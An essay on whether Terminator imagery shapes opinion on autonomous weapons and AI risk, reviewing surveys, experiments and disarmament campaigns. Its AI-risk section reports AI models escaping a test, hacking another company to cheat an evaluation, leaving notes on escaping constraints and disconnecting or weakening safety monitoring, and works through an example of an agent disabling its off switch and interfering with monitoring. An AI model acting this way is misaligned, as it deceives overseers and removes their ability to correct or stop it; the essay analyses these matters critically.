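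A more basic limitation is that a list of film titles can only remind people of films they already knew. If the Terminator films shaped American ideas about robots decades ago, they had influenced both halves of the sample before the survey began, and comparing the halves could not reveal that influence. Researchers would need a group of people who grew up without the films, and in the United States such a group would be unusual in many other ways.

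Researchers can avoid this problem by using a film that hardly anyone has seen. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, a full-length film about an ageing jewel thief and his robot helper, or another full-length film about journalists investigating a man who says he can travel in time. They left out six people who had already seen or heard of either film. So many people know *The Terminator* that a study using it could hardly do the same. The students who watched *Robot and Frank* came away with a clearer idea of what a humanlike robot is. Those with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. These results held two weeks later.

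The experiment had only 56 participants, mostly women, with an average age of 21, and its robot was friendly and did housework. The later steps are also correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned the films but not how clear or connected participants felt. Still, the study suggests that a two-hour film can change how people picture a machine they have never encountered. It would be surprising if this worked only for friendly robots, though a frightening film might not have an equal effect in the other direction.

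There is also some evidence on viewing and belief, but it concerns other technologies. In February 2024 researchers asked 1,015 American adults how often they watched science fiction and how likely they thought people were to develop mind uploading (copying a mind into a computer) and terraforming (making another planet habitable). Frequent viewers were slightly more likely than others to expect terraforming, but their expectations about mind uploading did not clearly differ. They also supported both technologies more. If watching science fiction taught people to treat whatever appears in it as fantasy, frequent viewers should have been more doubtful. But this is another correlation, and people who like the idea of living on Mars may seek out films about it.

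Bode and colleagues asked people directly whether popular portrayals of AI weapons had affected their thinking about regulating such weapons. In India 57% said yes, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France, while about half the Japanese respondents were unsure. But the survey had just described four kinds of story about AI in war, which made it easy to say yes. When asked to explain how the portrayals had influenced them, half the Indians and 42% of the Americans answered that they did not know.

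The story that respondents most often named as influential was that AI will produce smarter weapons, which can attack people or protect them. They named the machine uprising less often. In their own words, many worried that bad people would use the technology or that it would break down. Bode and colleagues suggest that the Terminator image "might be less influential than widely assumed". This is reasonable, but they did not measure the image's influence, because they designed the study to explore what people said rather than to establish causes.

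### Military need

Reminders of films seem to hardly change opinion, but arguments about military need can. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested such arguments in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Carpenter had earlier found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, and Horowitz wanted to know how firm that opposition was. He told some respondents that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives and others that they were not, and also varied whether the weapons would protect American troops. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

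The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, says that where no treaty covers a case, people are still protected by the "dictates of public conscience", among other principles. Campaigners have cited polls as evidence that autonomous weapons violate the clause. Horowitz thought it was too early to say so, because public opinion could still change with the context.

Carpenter objected that Horowitz had not measured conscience at all, because conscience concerns what people think is right, not what they think is useful. The laws of war require commanders to weigh military necessity against humanity, and she argued that Horowitz had presented people with only the necessity. His questions left out civilian deaths and the gradual dehumanisation of war. She wrote that he was asking people to "turn their consciences off" for long enough to answer, and compared his questions to the "ticking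 time-bomb" scenario, in which someone defends torture by imagining a case where only torture can save a city.

Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had left out arguments against the weapons because Carpenter had already shown that most people opposed them, and he was interested in whether arguments in favour could change their minds. He also pointed out that her questions mixed opposition to autonomy with opposition to weapons in general, since a pacifist would oppose any weapon, autonomous or not. He warned that many people have no settled opinion on such an obscure subject and make one up when polled.

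Carpenter seems right that agreeing to use a weapon in an emergency doesn't show that a person thinks it moral. Horowitz also seems right that a government that wants these weapons will talk about emergencies, and that a majority that shrinks when it does so is a fragile basis for a ban. Gallup's 2025 result, in which support for these weapons rose at the mention of foreign rivals, fits his account well. Opinion shifted when people learned what the weapons would be for, without any need to change how they pictured them.

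### Accidents, responsibility and dignity

A later experiment included the civilian deaths that Carpenter had found missing from Horowitz's questions. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-approved operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander has found what seems to be a training camp in a village and must choose between a drone whose human pilot picks the target and one whose computer program picks it. Either drone could kill civilians mistaken for insurgents. Respondents said which drone the commander should use.

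When the story included no figures for the risk of a mistake, only 7% of respondents chose the autonomous drone. This is not directly comparable to the 39% support Gallup found, because these respondents could reject autonomy and still carry out the attack with a piloted drone.

Other groups read how often each drone had misidentified civilians in earlier operations. The researchers report these results as odds ratios, so the percentages given here for these groups are approximate conversions. In the group without figures, 7% chose the autonomous drone. Telling people that the two drones were equally risky doubled the odds of choosing it, which raised the share to roughly 13%. Telling them that the autonomous drone was slightly less risky multiplied the odds by another ten, which raised the share to roughly 61%. A much larger safety advantage raised it to only about 66%, and that further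 increase could be due to chance.

So a small difference in accuracy raised support for the autonomous drone from a tiny minority to a majority, but about a third of people still refused it when it was clearly safer for civilians. Some of the opposition evidently comes from expecting the machine to make mistakes. In a separate survey by the same team, 300 Americans put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But even people who thought the risks were equal tended to prefer the human pilot, so expected mistakes don't explain all of the opposition.

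People who read that the drones were equally risky and that officers in the chain of command would answer for unlawful deaths chose the autonomous drone about as often as those who read only about equal risk. Yet more than half the people in another of the team's surveys thought it would be harder to hold anyone responsible for deaths that an autonomous drone caused. People seem to recognise the problem without basing their choice on it. Similarly, the 53% of opponents who told Ipsos that the weapons would be unaccountable may not oppose them for that reason, since they were agreeing with reasons on a list.

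The results on dignity are harder to interpret. Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that being killed by an algorithm treats a person as a mere object. A month after the experiment, the researchers asked the same people whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated method of execution would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. People who scored high on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but many chose it anyway when the piloted drone was more likely to hit civilians. In another survey, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a program and being killed by a human, although 41% thought the program was less ethical. People may well have a moral objection to machines that kill, but "dignity" does not seem to be the word they would use for it.

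Rosendorf and his colleagues mention that films about rampaging robots may have added to people's distrust of the machines. They didn't test this, but it is probably the most plausible way for films to matter. A person who has watched many robots go wrong might guess 55% for the autonomous drone, then reject it because of that guess and never think of a film. If asked for reasons, that person would talk about civilians. But one sentence about accuracy changed most people's choice in the experiment, which shows how weak such an influence would be against specific information. The respondents had to accept the accuracy figures as part of the story, though, whereas a citizen who heard them from a defence ministry might reasonably doubt them.

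### Why a familiar picture may change few opinions

Young and Carpenter, like Russell, noticed Terminator pictures on news articles, but these are impressions rather than counts. Even if every article carried such a picture, average opinion might barely change.

Repetition is one reason. Editors choose a Terminator because readers recognise it at once, but those readers have already seen it many times, so one more picture adds little. And if the same picture illustrates articles about drones, chatbots and job losses, readers can't learn from it which of these is dangerous, or whether the drone can distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

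The image may also push people in opposite directions. To use invented numbers again, suppose that 1,000 people see it, and that 60 start opposing the weapons because the skull frightens them, while 50 stop opposing them because they decide the subject is silly. The image has changed 110 minds, but opposition has risen by only 10 people, or one percentage point, and a survey of ordinary size would be too small to detect that. Carpenter's and Young's results are therefore consistent with an image that has no effect or one that has two effects that nearly cancel out.

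Surveys may also miss the people the "Terminator" image affects most. A diplomat who is embarrassed to raise "killer robots" with a minister matters more to a treaty than a thousand members of the public, but a survey of 1,000 Americans is unlikely to include one. The image could therefore influence which warnings officials take seriously without changing the results of national polls.

Most importantly, the experiments measured whether people opposed the weapons, while Russell's complaint is that the pictures make people think the weapons aren't real. A person can firmly oppose a weapon and still believe it is fifty years away. Young and Carpenter's findings do not contradict Russell, because they didn't ask people whether they thought the weapons existed. Repeating their experiment with one more question, on whether any army already has a weapon that chooses its own targets, would be an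 easy way to find out whether he is right.

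## What the Terminator gets wrong and right about danger from AI

Journalists also use the Terminator's name for the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity, which has little to do with drones. Euronews' *The 'Terminator scenario'* (2026) discusses how realistic this is, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, warned about developing AI too fast. Researchers can take the possibility seriously without believing in Skynet. But their argument has a few things in common with the film, and these are easy to dismiss along with the time travel.

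### Five parts of the film's picture

In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997, and war follows. The serious argument for danger from AI doesn't depend on AI being conscious. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell wrote in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". They attributed it to running an "optimization process" more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. An optimization process is anything that searches for actions that score well against an objective, as a chess program does.

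An AI that was indifferent to people could also harm them without hating them. A company that drains a marsh to build houses doesn't hate the frogs, but it destroys their habitat without considering them.

The robots in the Terminator films have humanoid bodies for visual effect. A program with an internet connection can break into computers or move money without a body.

The sudden revolt is a harder case, because some researchers do fear that an AI could improve so quickly that people would have no time to react. *Skynet on the Brain*, an essay by a sceptic who thinks the films are shaping AI policy, compares this "fast takeoff" to the film's Judgment Day. But the argument works just as well if people hand over control bit by bit over twenty years. Muir thinks the gradual arrival of AI weapons makes them far more dangerous than a sudden awakening would. That seems doubtful as a general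 rule, since slow change leaves time to notice mistakes, but people do get used to things they would have refused if proposed all at once.

An AI could be dangerous without controlling military weapons, but giving it that control removes several steps between a mistake and a catastrophe. In the second film, the military removes human decisions from strategic defence weeks before Skynet becomes self-aware. A real government could do the same with AI that isn't conscious.

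The film comes closest to the serious argument when Skynet's operators try to switch it off and it attacks to stop them. A real system might also resist being switched off, for reasons other than fear.

### The argument without the film

The argument has three premises:

1. People build capable AI systems that pursue objectives.
2. The objective a system pursues can differ from what people want.
3. A capable system may resist correction, because correction would stop it from achieving its objective.

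If all three are true of a system that can defeat every attempt to stop it, people could permanently lose control, even though nobody intended this and the machine felt nothing. The premises do not establish when this might happen or how likely it is. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%, which is low but far higher than the risk most people would accept when boarding a plane.

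Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who used to run the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, rejects the premise that capable AI will have objectives. In *AI will empower us, not exterminate us* he argued that intelligence is not the same as autonomy, since a program could be brilliant at answering questions and never do anything else. He is right that such a program is conceivable. But the premise is about what people actually build, and companies build AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves because customers want the tasks done. Even a program that only answers questions could be dangerous if someone connects it to a tool that acts on the answers.

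The strongest practical objection to the second premise is that engineers are used to making dangerous machines safe. *Skynet on the Brain* takes this objection from Isaac Asimov, who complained of a "Frankenstein complex" in stories where every artificial being turns on its maker. Asimov thought a sane society would build constraints into its robots, as it does into elevators and power saws. But the rule for an elevator is easy to write down (don't move while the doors are open), whereas nobody knows how to write down what people want in general. Asimov's own robots have three carefully worded laws, and many of his plots depend on those laws having consequences that nobody foresaw.

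Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a more philosophical objection in a 2022 article, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites. They argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. An AI that could outwit all of humanity would need general intelligence, which should include the ability to think about whether its goals are worth pursuing. An AI that kept a foolish goal however clever it became would have only instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goal it has. If so, the claim that an AI could outwit humanity can't be combined with the claim that it would keep a foolish goal. One reply is that instrumental skill may be enough, since a system that was very good at planning, programming and persuasion could do a lot of damage without questioning its goal. The ability to reflect on a goal also doesn't guarantee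 a better one, and plenty of thoughtful people have done terrible things.

An AI could resist being switched off without fearing death, because being switched off can stop it from finishing its task. This answers the objection to the third premise, which is that evolution gave animals a fear of death but nobody has given one to software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 for not finishing, and that there is a 10% chance someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it disables the switch, and the time and effort this takes lower its score by 0.02, its expected score is 0.98. An agent that only maximises its expected score will disable the switch.

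Its developers could add a penalty of 0.5 for tampering whenever they catch it. If they catch one attempt in ten, the expected penalty is 0.05, and tampering still has the higher expected value (0.93 against 0.9). If they catch three in ten, the expected penalty is 0.15, the value of tampering falls to 0.83, and the agent leaves the switch alone. So in this example safety depends on how good the monitoring is, and the agent has a reason to interfere with it.

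Real AI systems are messier than this agent, and developers can aim for a different design. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want. If a person reaches for the switch, such a machine has evidence that it was about to do something wrong, and therefore a reason to let the person turn it off. The third premise is that a capable system *may* resist, and this work is an attempt to build capable systems that don't.

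### What misbehaving AI has looked like so far

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models did it to get the answers to an evaluation and cheat on it. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, they exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and OpenAI did not notice for several days. The Associated Press story *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) reports that 22 July became known as "Skynet Day".

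Very little of the incident resembled Skynet. Nobody has shown that the models were conscious or wished anyone harm, and they had no bodies or weapons. But the first two premises describe the incident quite well. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, while the models pursued a high score, and stealing the answers helped only with the score.

The evidence that they resisted correction is weaker. Platformer quotes a Reuters report in which people familiar with the matter said an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. One of them also said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether any of this was linked to the break-in.

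In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed further cases. OpenAI described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and Anthropic described models that worked around restrictions on real websites when they should have stopped. This behavior is closer to the Terminator's refusal to give up on a task than to Skynet's war on humanity.

Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, collected reactions from people who were unimpressed by the July break-in. One called it a marketing pitch. AI companies do benefit when their products seem powerful, but losing control of its models, letting them attack a partner and having the police involved would be a strange way for OpenAI to advertise. Another wrote that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action". That could well be true, but a system with no intentions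 of its own can still do harm while carrying out a task that people gave it.

A third critic said the model had learned from "Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". If so, science fiction could add to the danger even if it predicts the future poorly, because a model trained on thousands of stories about machines escaping may have learned how such stories go. Nobody has shown that *The Terminator* played any part in what happened in July.

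The incident also leaves the argument's conclusion untested. Hugging Face used other AI models to defend itself, and humanity did not permanently lose control of anything. But the incident does undermine the idea that an AI must become self-aware before it can do something its makers did not want.

### A weapon that obeys and a system that doesn't

People who say "Terminator" often mean both of the film's dangerous machines, Skynet and the Terminator it sends. Skynet stops obeying humans, while the Terminator does exactly what Skynet sent it to do. When it kills the wrong Sarah Connors, it is making a targeting error, not disobeying. The reprogrammed Terminator in the second film obeys John just as faithfully.

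An autonomous weapon is dangerous mainly in the way the Terminator is, because it does what it was sent to do. On the Ukrainian account, the drone in Zaporizhzhia would have blown up a petrol station if it had worked perfectly. The three premises describe the kind of danger Skynet poses, where a system pursues something its operators didn't want and they can't easily stop it.

The remedies differ as well. A treaty that limits a weapon's targets, range and buyers does little about a system that ignores its limits. And if researchers learned to make machines obey perfectly, autonomous weapons would become more useful to a dictator, who could rely on them to carry out orders that human soldiers might refuse.

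Some military AI fits neither description. When details emerged of Lavender, a program Israel has used in Gaza, a Reddit user wrote that Skynet was here. Kellman and Bahr report that Lavender scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. Israel's military says its analysts, together with senior officers, independently examine the proposed targets. Lavender does not carry out attacks itself, and there are no reports of it acting against instructions. Comparing it to Skynet doesn't help answer the serious questions about it, which are how good the scores are and how carefully people check them.

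The two dangers meet when people give an AI authority over weapons and cannot take it back in time. James Cameron, who made the first two films, told the Canadian broadcaster CTV in 2023 that the weaponisation of AI was the biggest danger, because "you have no ability to de-escalate". In a 2025 interview with Rolling Stone, which The Daily Beast's *James Cameron Says AI May Cause ‘Terminator-Style’ Nuclear Apocalypse* quotes, he saw a continuing danger in combining AI with weapons, "even up to the level of nuclear weapon systems". *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"*, from GamesRadar+, reports his reasoning that war now leaves so little time to decide that only a superintelligence could keep up, though he added that people might be smart enough to keep a human involved.

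Even an obedient machine could start a nuclear war like the one in James Cameron's *The Terminator*. In September 1983, a year before the film came out, the Soviet early-warning system signalled an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. A machine following orders to retaliate might have started a nuclear war that night. If the machine also resisted correction, an officer who realised the mistake a minute later might not have been able to call off the launch.

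The point about decision time doesn't depend on Cameron's authority or on the film. He is a film-maker, not an expert on nuclear command, and Kellman and Bahr doubt that he meant *The Terminator* as a warning, since he reportedly got the idea from a fever dream.

### Whether the film hides the danger or created the fear

Russell's complaint about Terminator pictures applies to AI in general as well as to weapons. If people mistake the film for the argument that AI is dangerous, they will think they can refute the argument by pointing out that computers aren't conscious. The critic who blamed sci-fi for the Hugging Face attack began with "It's not sentient", which rebuts only the claim that it is. Platformer replied that a company whose data is being stolen probably won't care. One remark on social media is only an illustration. The phrase "Skynet Day" may also have drawn attention to an incident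 that many people would otherwise have ignored.

Other sceptics think the argument for AI risk was always weak and that the fear comes from fiction or hype. If so, one might expect experts to be calmer than the public. In MIT Technology Review in 2016, Etzioni tried to show that they were, although he blamed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the fear, not *The Terminator*. He asked fellows of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that 80 of them, or 41%, answered. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity.

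Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered the survey himself with "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known researchers worried about AI as unconcerned. Bostrom did not claim that superintelligence was close, and he had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the danger. More than half of those who responded saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Dafoe and Russell also asked whether Etzioni would ignore climate change because its worst effects were decades away.

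Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He kept his other objections. Dafoe and Russell were clearly right about the survey, since a date is not a judgement about danger. Their own figure also needs some care, because "on balance bad" includes outcomes much less severe than extinction.

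Etzioni later suggested some warning signs for when to start worrying. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post summarising his article, lists among them fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, such as puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities and language models solve the pronoun puzzles, so anyone who was waiting for Etzioni's signs has less reason to wait.

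*Skynet on the Brain* argues against the film more directly. People judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and a metal skeleton walking through fire comes to mind easily. The essay also finds the film's plot in the warnings of experts who would never cite it. These warnings involve a single moment when everything changes, an opponent with almost unlimited powers, and dwindling time to act. According to the essay, this is the plot of Judgment Day, not a description of a language model "predicting the next token".

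The essay then concedes that the origin of a fear doesn't show whether the fear is justified, and that several researchers have reasons for concern that don't come from films. The dates support this, since Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described the problem of machines with badly specified objectives in 1960, more than two decades before *The Terminator*. An older story such as *Frankenstein* (1818) could still have influenced him, but anyone can examine the premises of his argument, and their strength doesn't depend on what inspired it.

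Films may still affect how likely or urgent people think the danger is. Someone who accepts the three premises could put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or at 50%, and because there is so little direct evidence, a vivid picture can influence that estimate more. That is a good reason to ask people how they arrived at their estimates, including those who put the chance at zero.

### Whether talk of machine revolt distracts from present harm

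The third complaint is that talk of an AI apocalypse draws attention away from present dangers. In September 2026, amid a wave of apocalyptic warnings, Jacobin introduced its interview with Robert Sparrow by saying that the debate had lost sight of AI weapons that were "already being used to kill people right now". Sparrow himself is also concerned with the present. He sees little to worry about in an anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, but he worries more about machines that take over larger decisions about targets, which he expects to become the future of war unless people organise to stop it.

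A few days later Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) blamed exaggerated claims about AI for encouraging its use in war and medicine before it was ready. This complaint is different from the one about distraction. An officer who has heard that AI will soon outthink humanity may trust a program that proposes targets too readily, even if people are still paying attention to it.

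Scientists have made the same complaint for years. In 2023 an editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, which criticises the editorial. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence are easy to tell, but this doesn't make superintelligence "where the greatest risk lies".

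Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such stories reduce concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

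The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
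|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

Only one of the six results suggests that existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests, three or four would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the threshold, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate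 harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. But the experiments measured people's ratings, not how institutions divide their time and money. A person can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, while a parliament has limited hours and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave out documented harms.

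In *Strong and weak AI narratives*, Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024) call stories about machines with human or superhuman abilities "strong" AI narratives, and accounts of what existing systems do "weak" ones. They stress that the weak ones matter more to most people's lives, and they fear that strong ones could "derail" policy on present harms and draw money away from addressing them. One of their examples is military policy, where they cite research that found traces of the Terminator and Alien films in American plans for autonomous systems. They also cite research that treats such narratives as a way to deter enemies, who may fear a weapon more if it sounds almost human.

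Bory and colleagues' paper is conceptual and does not measure whether attention or money has moved. Some of its examples count against the fear of distraction. They find strong narratives mostly in speeches and the opening pages of policy documents, while the rules themselves deal with existing systems. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has detailed provisions on areas including education, migration and access to public services, although legislators wrote it during the loudest debate yet about extinction. The Act excludes military AI because national security belongs to the member states, not because superintelligence had distracted anyone.

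They also single out the Future of Life Institute as a dangerous example of long-term thinking, because its 2023 letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. But the institute also campaigns against autonomous weapons, and Russell has warned about both dangers for years. People who worry about one often worry about the other, so it is hard to treat the two causes simply as rivals.

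The distinction between strong and weak AI has also become harder to apply. Bory and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all existing systems were limited to particular domains and that strong AI belonged to science fiction. The models that attacked Hugging Face were not conscious, as far as anyone knows, but it is hard to call a system narrow when it finds an unknown software flaw, escapes through it and breaks into another company. Reporting on the attack meant writing about a present harm and a possible future one in the same article.

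*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms AI does now could make other threats to humanity worse. Autonomous weapons are a plausible example. If two nuclear powers let software choose targets near a shared border, a mistake by an ordinary drone could start a crisis that leaves their leaders only minutes to think.

Nobody has yet tested the distraction claim for weapons. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss are mostly civilian, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, and few people would confuse these with the machines in The Terminator. A drone that chooses its own targets is much easier to confuse with them. Someone who has just read about superintelligence might worry more about the drone, or might decide that drones and superintelligence both belong to the distant future.

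## How campaigners tried to stop sounding like science fiction

Disarmament groups took years to start working on autonomous weapons, partly because they feared looking silly. Charli Carpenter, whose surveys found little sign that films explain public opposition to the weapons, investigated this fear in her 2016 article on the campaign, *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*. She interviewed leading campaigners in depth and took part in important campaign events as a participant observer, so she could compare what people told her with what they did.

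Interviews are a good way to find out why a group chose its name or logo, because few other people know, but they can't show whether the choice worked. Campaigners may remember their decisions as more deliberate than they were. Carpenter also had only one campaign to study, so she could not see how a different name would have done. She sympathised with the campaigners too, and in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014) she defended them against the charge of spreading Hollywood hype.

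### The "giggle factor"

When scientists began raising the alarm about autonomous weapons in about 2007, journalists were already comparing the weapons with *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series about a robot revolt. In 2009 a group of scientists and philosophers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which asked established disarmament groups for help, but they declined. Carpenter found that a "giggle factor" kept these groups away between 2007 and 2010. They expected people either to treat the subject as science fiction or to accuse them of stirring up fears from films. An officer at Human Rights Watch spoke of having no taste for science-fiction issues.

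This is fairly strong evidence that resembling a film can hinder a warning, at least among the professionals who choose what to campaign about.

Ridicule was probably not the only reason, though. Human Rights Watch and its allies had been working on cluster munitions, which had killed and maimed many civilians and which states banned in 2008. An officer with a limited budget could sensibly prefer to work on a weapon that was already harming people.

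Autonomous weapons became much easier to imagine partly because American drones were killing people in Pakistan and Yemen, and the public had begun to argue about those deaths. The drones had pilots, but campaigners could now start from a weapon the public already knew. The comparison also caused some confusion. Human Rights Watch (2023) was still calling armed drones "precursors" to killer robots, which is reasonable as a forecast but may leave readers unsure whether a person chose the target of the drone strike they saw on the news.

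In 2012, Article 36 became the first non-governmental organisation to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed that October and launched publicly the following April. Its members then had to deal with the issue's association with science fiction, which had kept most of them away from it. They described their work as "de-science-fictionalizing" the issue, or moving it from fantasy back to present fact. They used several tactics, each of which had a drawback.

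### A legal argument and a lurid name

Article 36, named after a treaty provision that calls on states to scrutinise new weapons, made a legal argument. It began with existing munitions that go off automatically when a victim comes near. Soldiers can rarely use these in a way that separates military targets from civilians, the group said, and autonomous weapons would have the same fault. This argument doesn't depend on a forecast, and a government's legal adviser can examine it without thinking about robots. But few newspapers would put it on the front page, and opponents can reply that navies have used sensor-triggered weapons for decades without much trouble.

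Campaigners who used legal language still worried about ridicule. The first non-governmental organisation to issue a statement on the subject conceded that some people might dismiss it as "science fiction".

Human Rights Watch chose a much more attention-grabbing title for its fifty-page report, *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. According to Carpenter's study, the "killer robots" title brought record downloads, along with Terminator pictures in the press. Most of the report was about law, ethics and policy, which the title did little to describe. Rose Eveleth wrote in The Atlantic that choosing the name was "the smartest thing the movement has done".

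Downloads show curiosity rather than agreement, and surveys have found no significant effect of the label on opinion. The label was useful because it got people to look. Its disadvantage is clear in an interview with Peter Asaro, a campaign spokesperson, reproduced by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Asaro had gone to Geneva to talk about a protocol to the CCW, but the interviewer's first question was about the Terminator and whether anyone could build a human-like killer robot in the foreseeable future.

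Campaigners tried to limit the damage by using different terms for the public and for officials. They used "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people would understand it. With governments and military lawyers, they talked about "fully autonomous weapons", "situational awareness" and "meaningful human control". They couldn't keep the two audiences fully separate, because ministers also read newspapers and opponents could quote the press releases in meetings.

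### Mentioning the films, or leaving them out

Marc Garlasco, a veteran disarmament campaigner, told Carpenter that the films were "the elephant in the room" if nobody mentioned them. He thought it worked better to bring them up first and then turn to the real world. He compared the name "killer robots" to an insult that a character in *Game of Thrones* wears as armour.

Human Rights Watch followed this advice in 2023, conceding in half a sentence that killer robots were "the plot of a hundred science fiction movies". It added that the threat was "very real" and went on to discuss weapons that treat people as data. Such a concession pre-empts the sceptic's joke, but each denial also repeats the comparison. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, said its first press release had explained that it was not talking about the Terminator, and she was still having to say so a year later.

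The campaign was less consistent about films than Carpenter suggested when she wrote that its official materials had "stayed on message". Her bibliography lists two 2014 articles by Wareham: "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", on the campaign's website, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", on Human Rights Watch's. Editors often choose headlines, and Carpenter reports that authors were dismayed by some of theirs, but that is a weaker excuse for an article on the campaign's own site.

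Some allies cheerfully used the films. In January 2013 Tom Malinowski, who had been Human Rights Watch's Washington director, made a satirical Terminator video in a personal capacity for a debate on a legal blog. In Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), Carpenter suggests that silly references like this can make an argument less tense and give people who disagree something to laugh about together. That may be true among specialists who already know the legal arguments, but a stranger who saw only the video would probably remember the robot rather than the arguments.

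Asaro took the opposite approach. He says in Carpenter's study that he deliberately left out the "Skynet" angle so that opponents could not answer him by pointing out that computers aren't conscious. This also kept the campaign to a single subject, although some of its supporters also worry about losing control of AI. But the audience can still bring up Skynet themselves, as Asaro's interviewer did.

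### A friendly robot and the colour red

The campaign's mascot was David Wreckham, a friendly, unarmed robot whose name is a pun on the footballer David Beckham. Photographers could use him instead of a metal skeleton. He also helped the campaign reassure roboticists, whose support it needed, that it did not object to robots. Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who chaired ICRAC, made the same point in Mother Jones' *Lethal Battlefield Robots* (2013): "my vacuum is an autonomous robot". He wanted to prohibit only what he called the "kill function".

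David Wreckham, a charming robot mascot, does little to help people recognise autonomous weapons. He looks nothing like a loitering munition, and he keeps people associating the word "robot" with a body that has a head and arms.

The campaign chose gears and crosshairs for its logo. Carpenter records a dispute over whether to use red, which attracts attention but is also the colour of the Terminator's eyes. The choice mattered to the disarmament experts because they had already seen what newspapers did with their title.

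### Opponents used the films too

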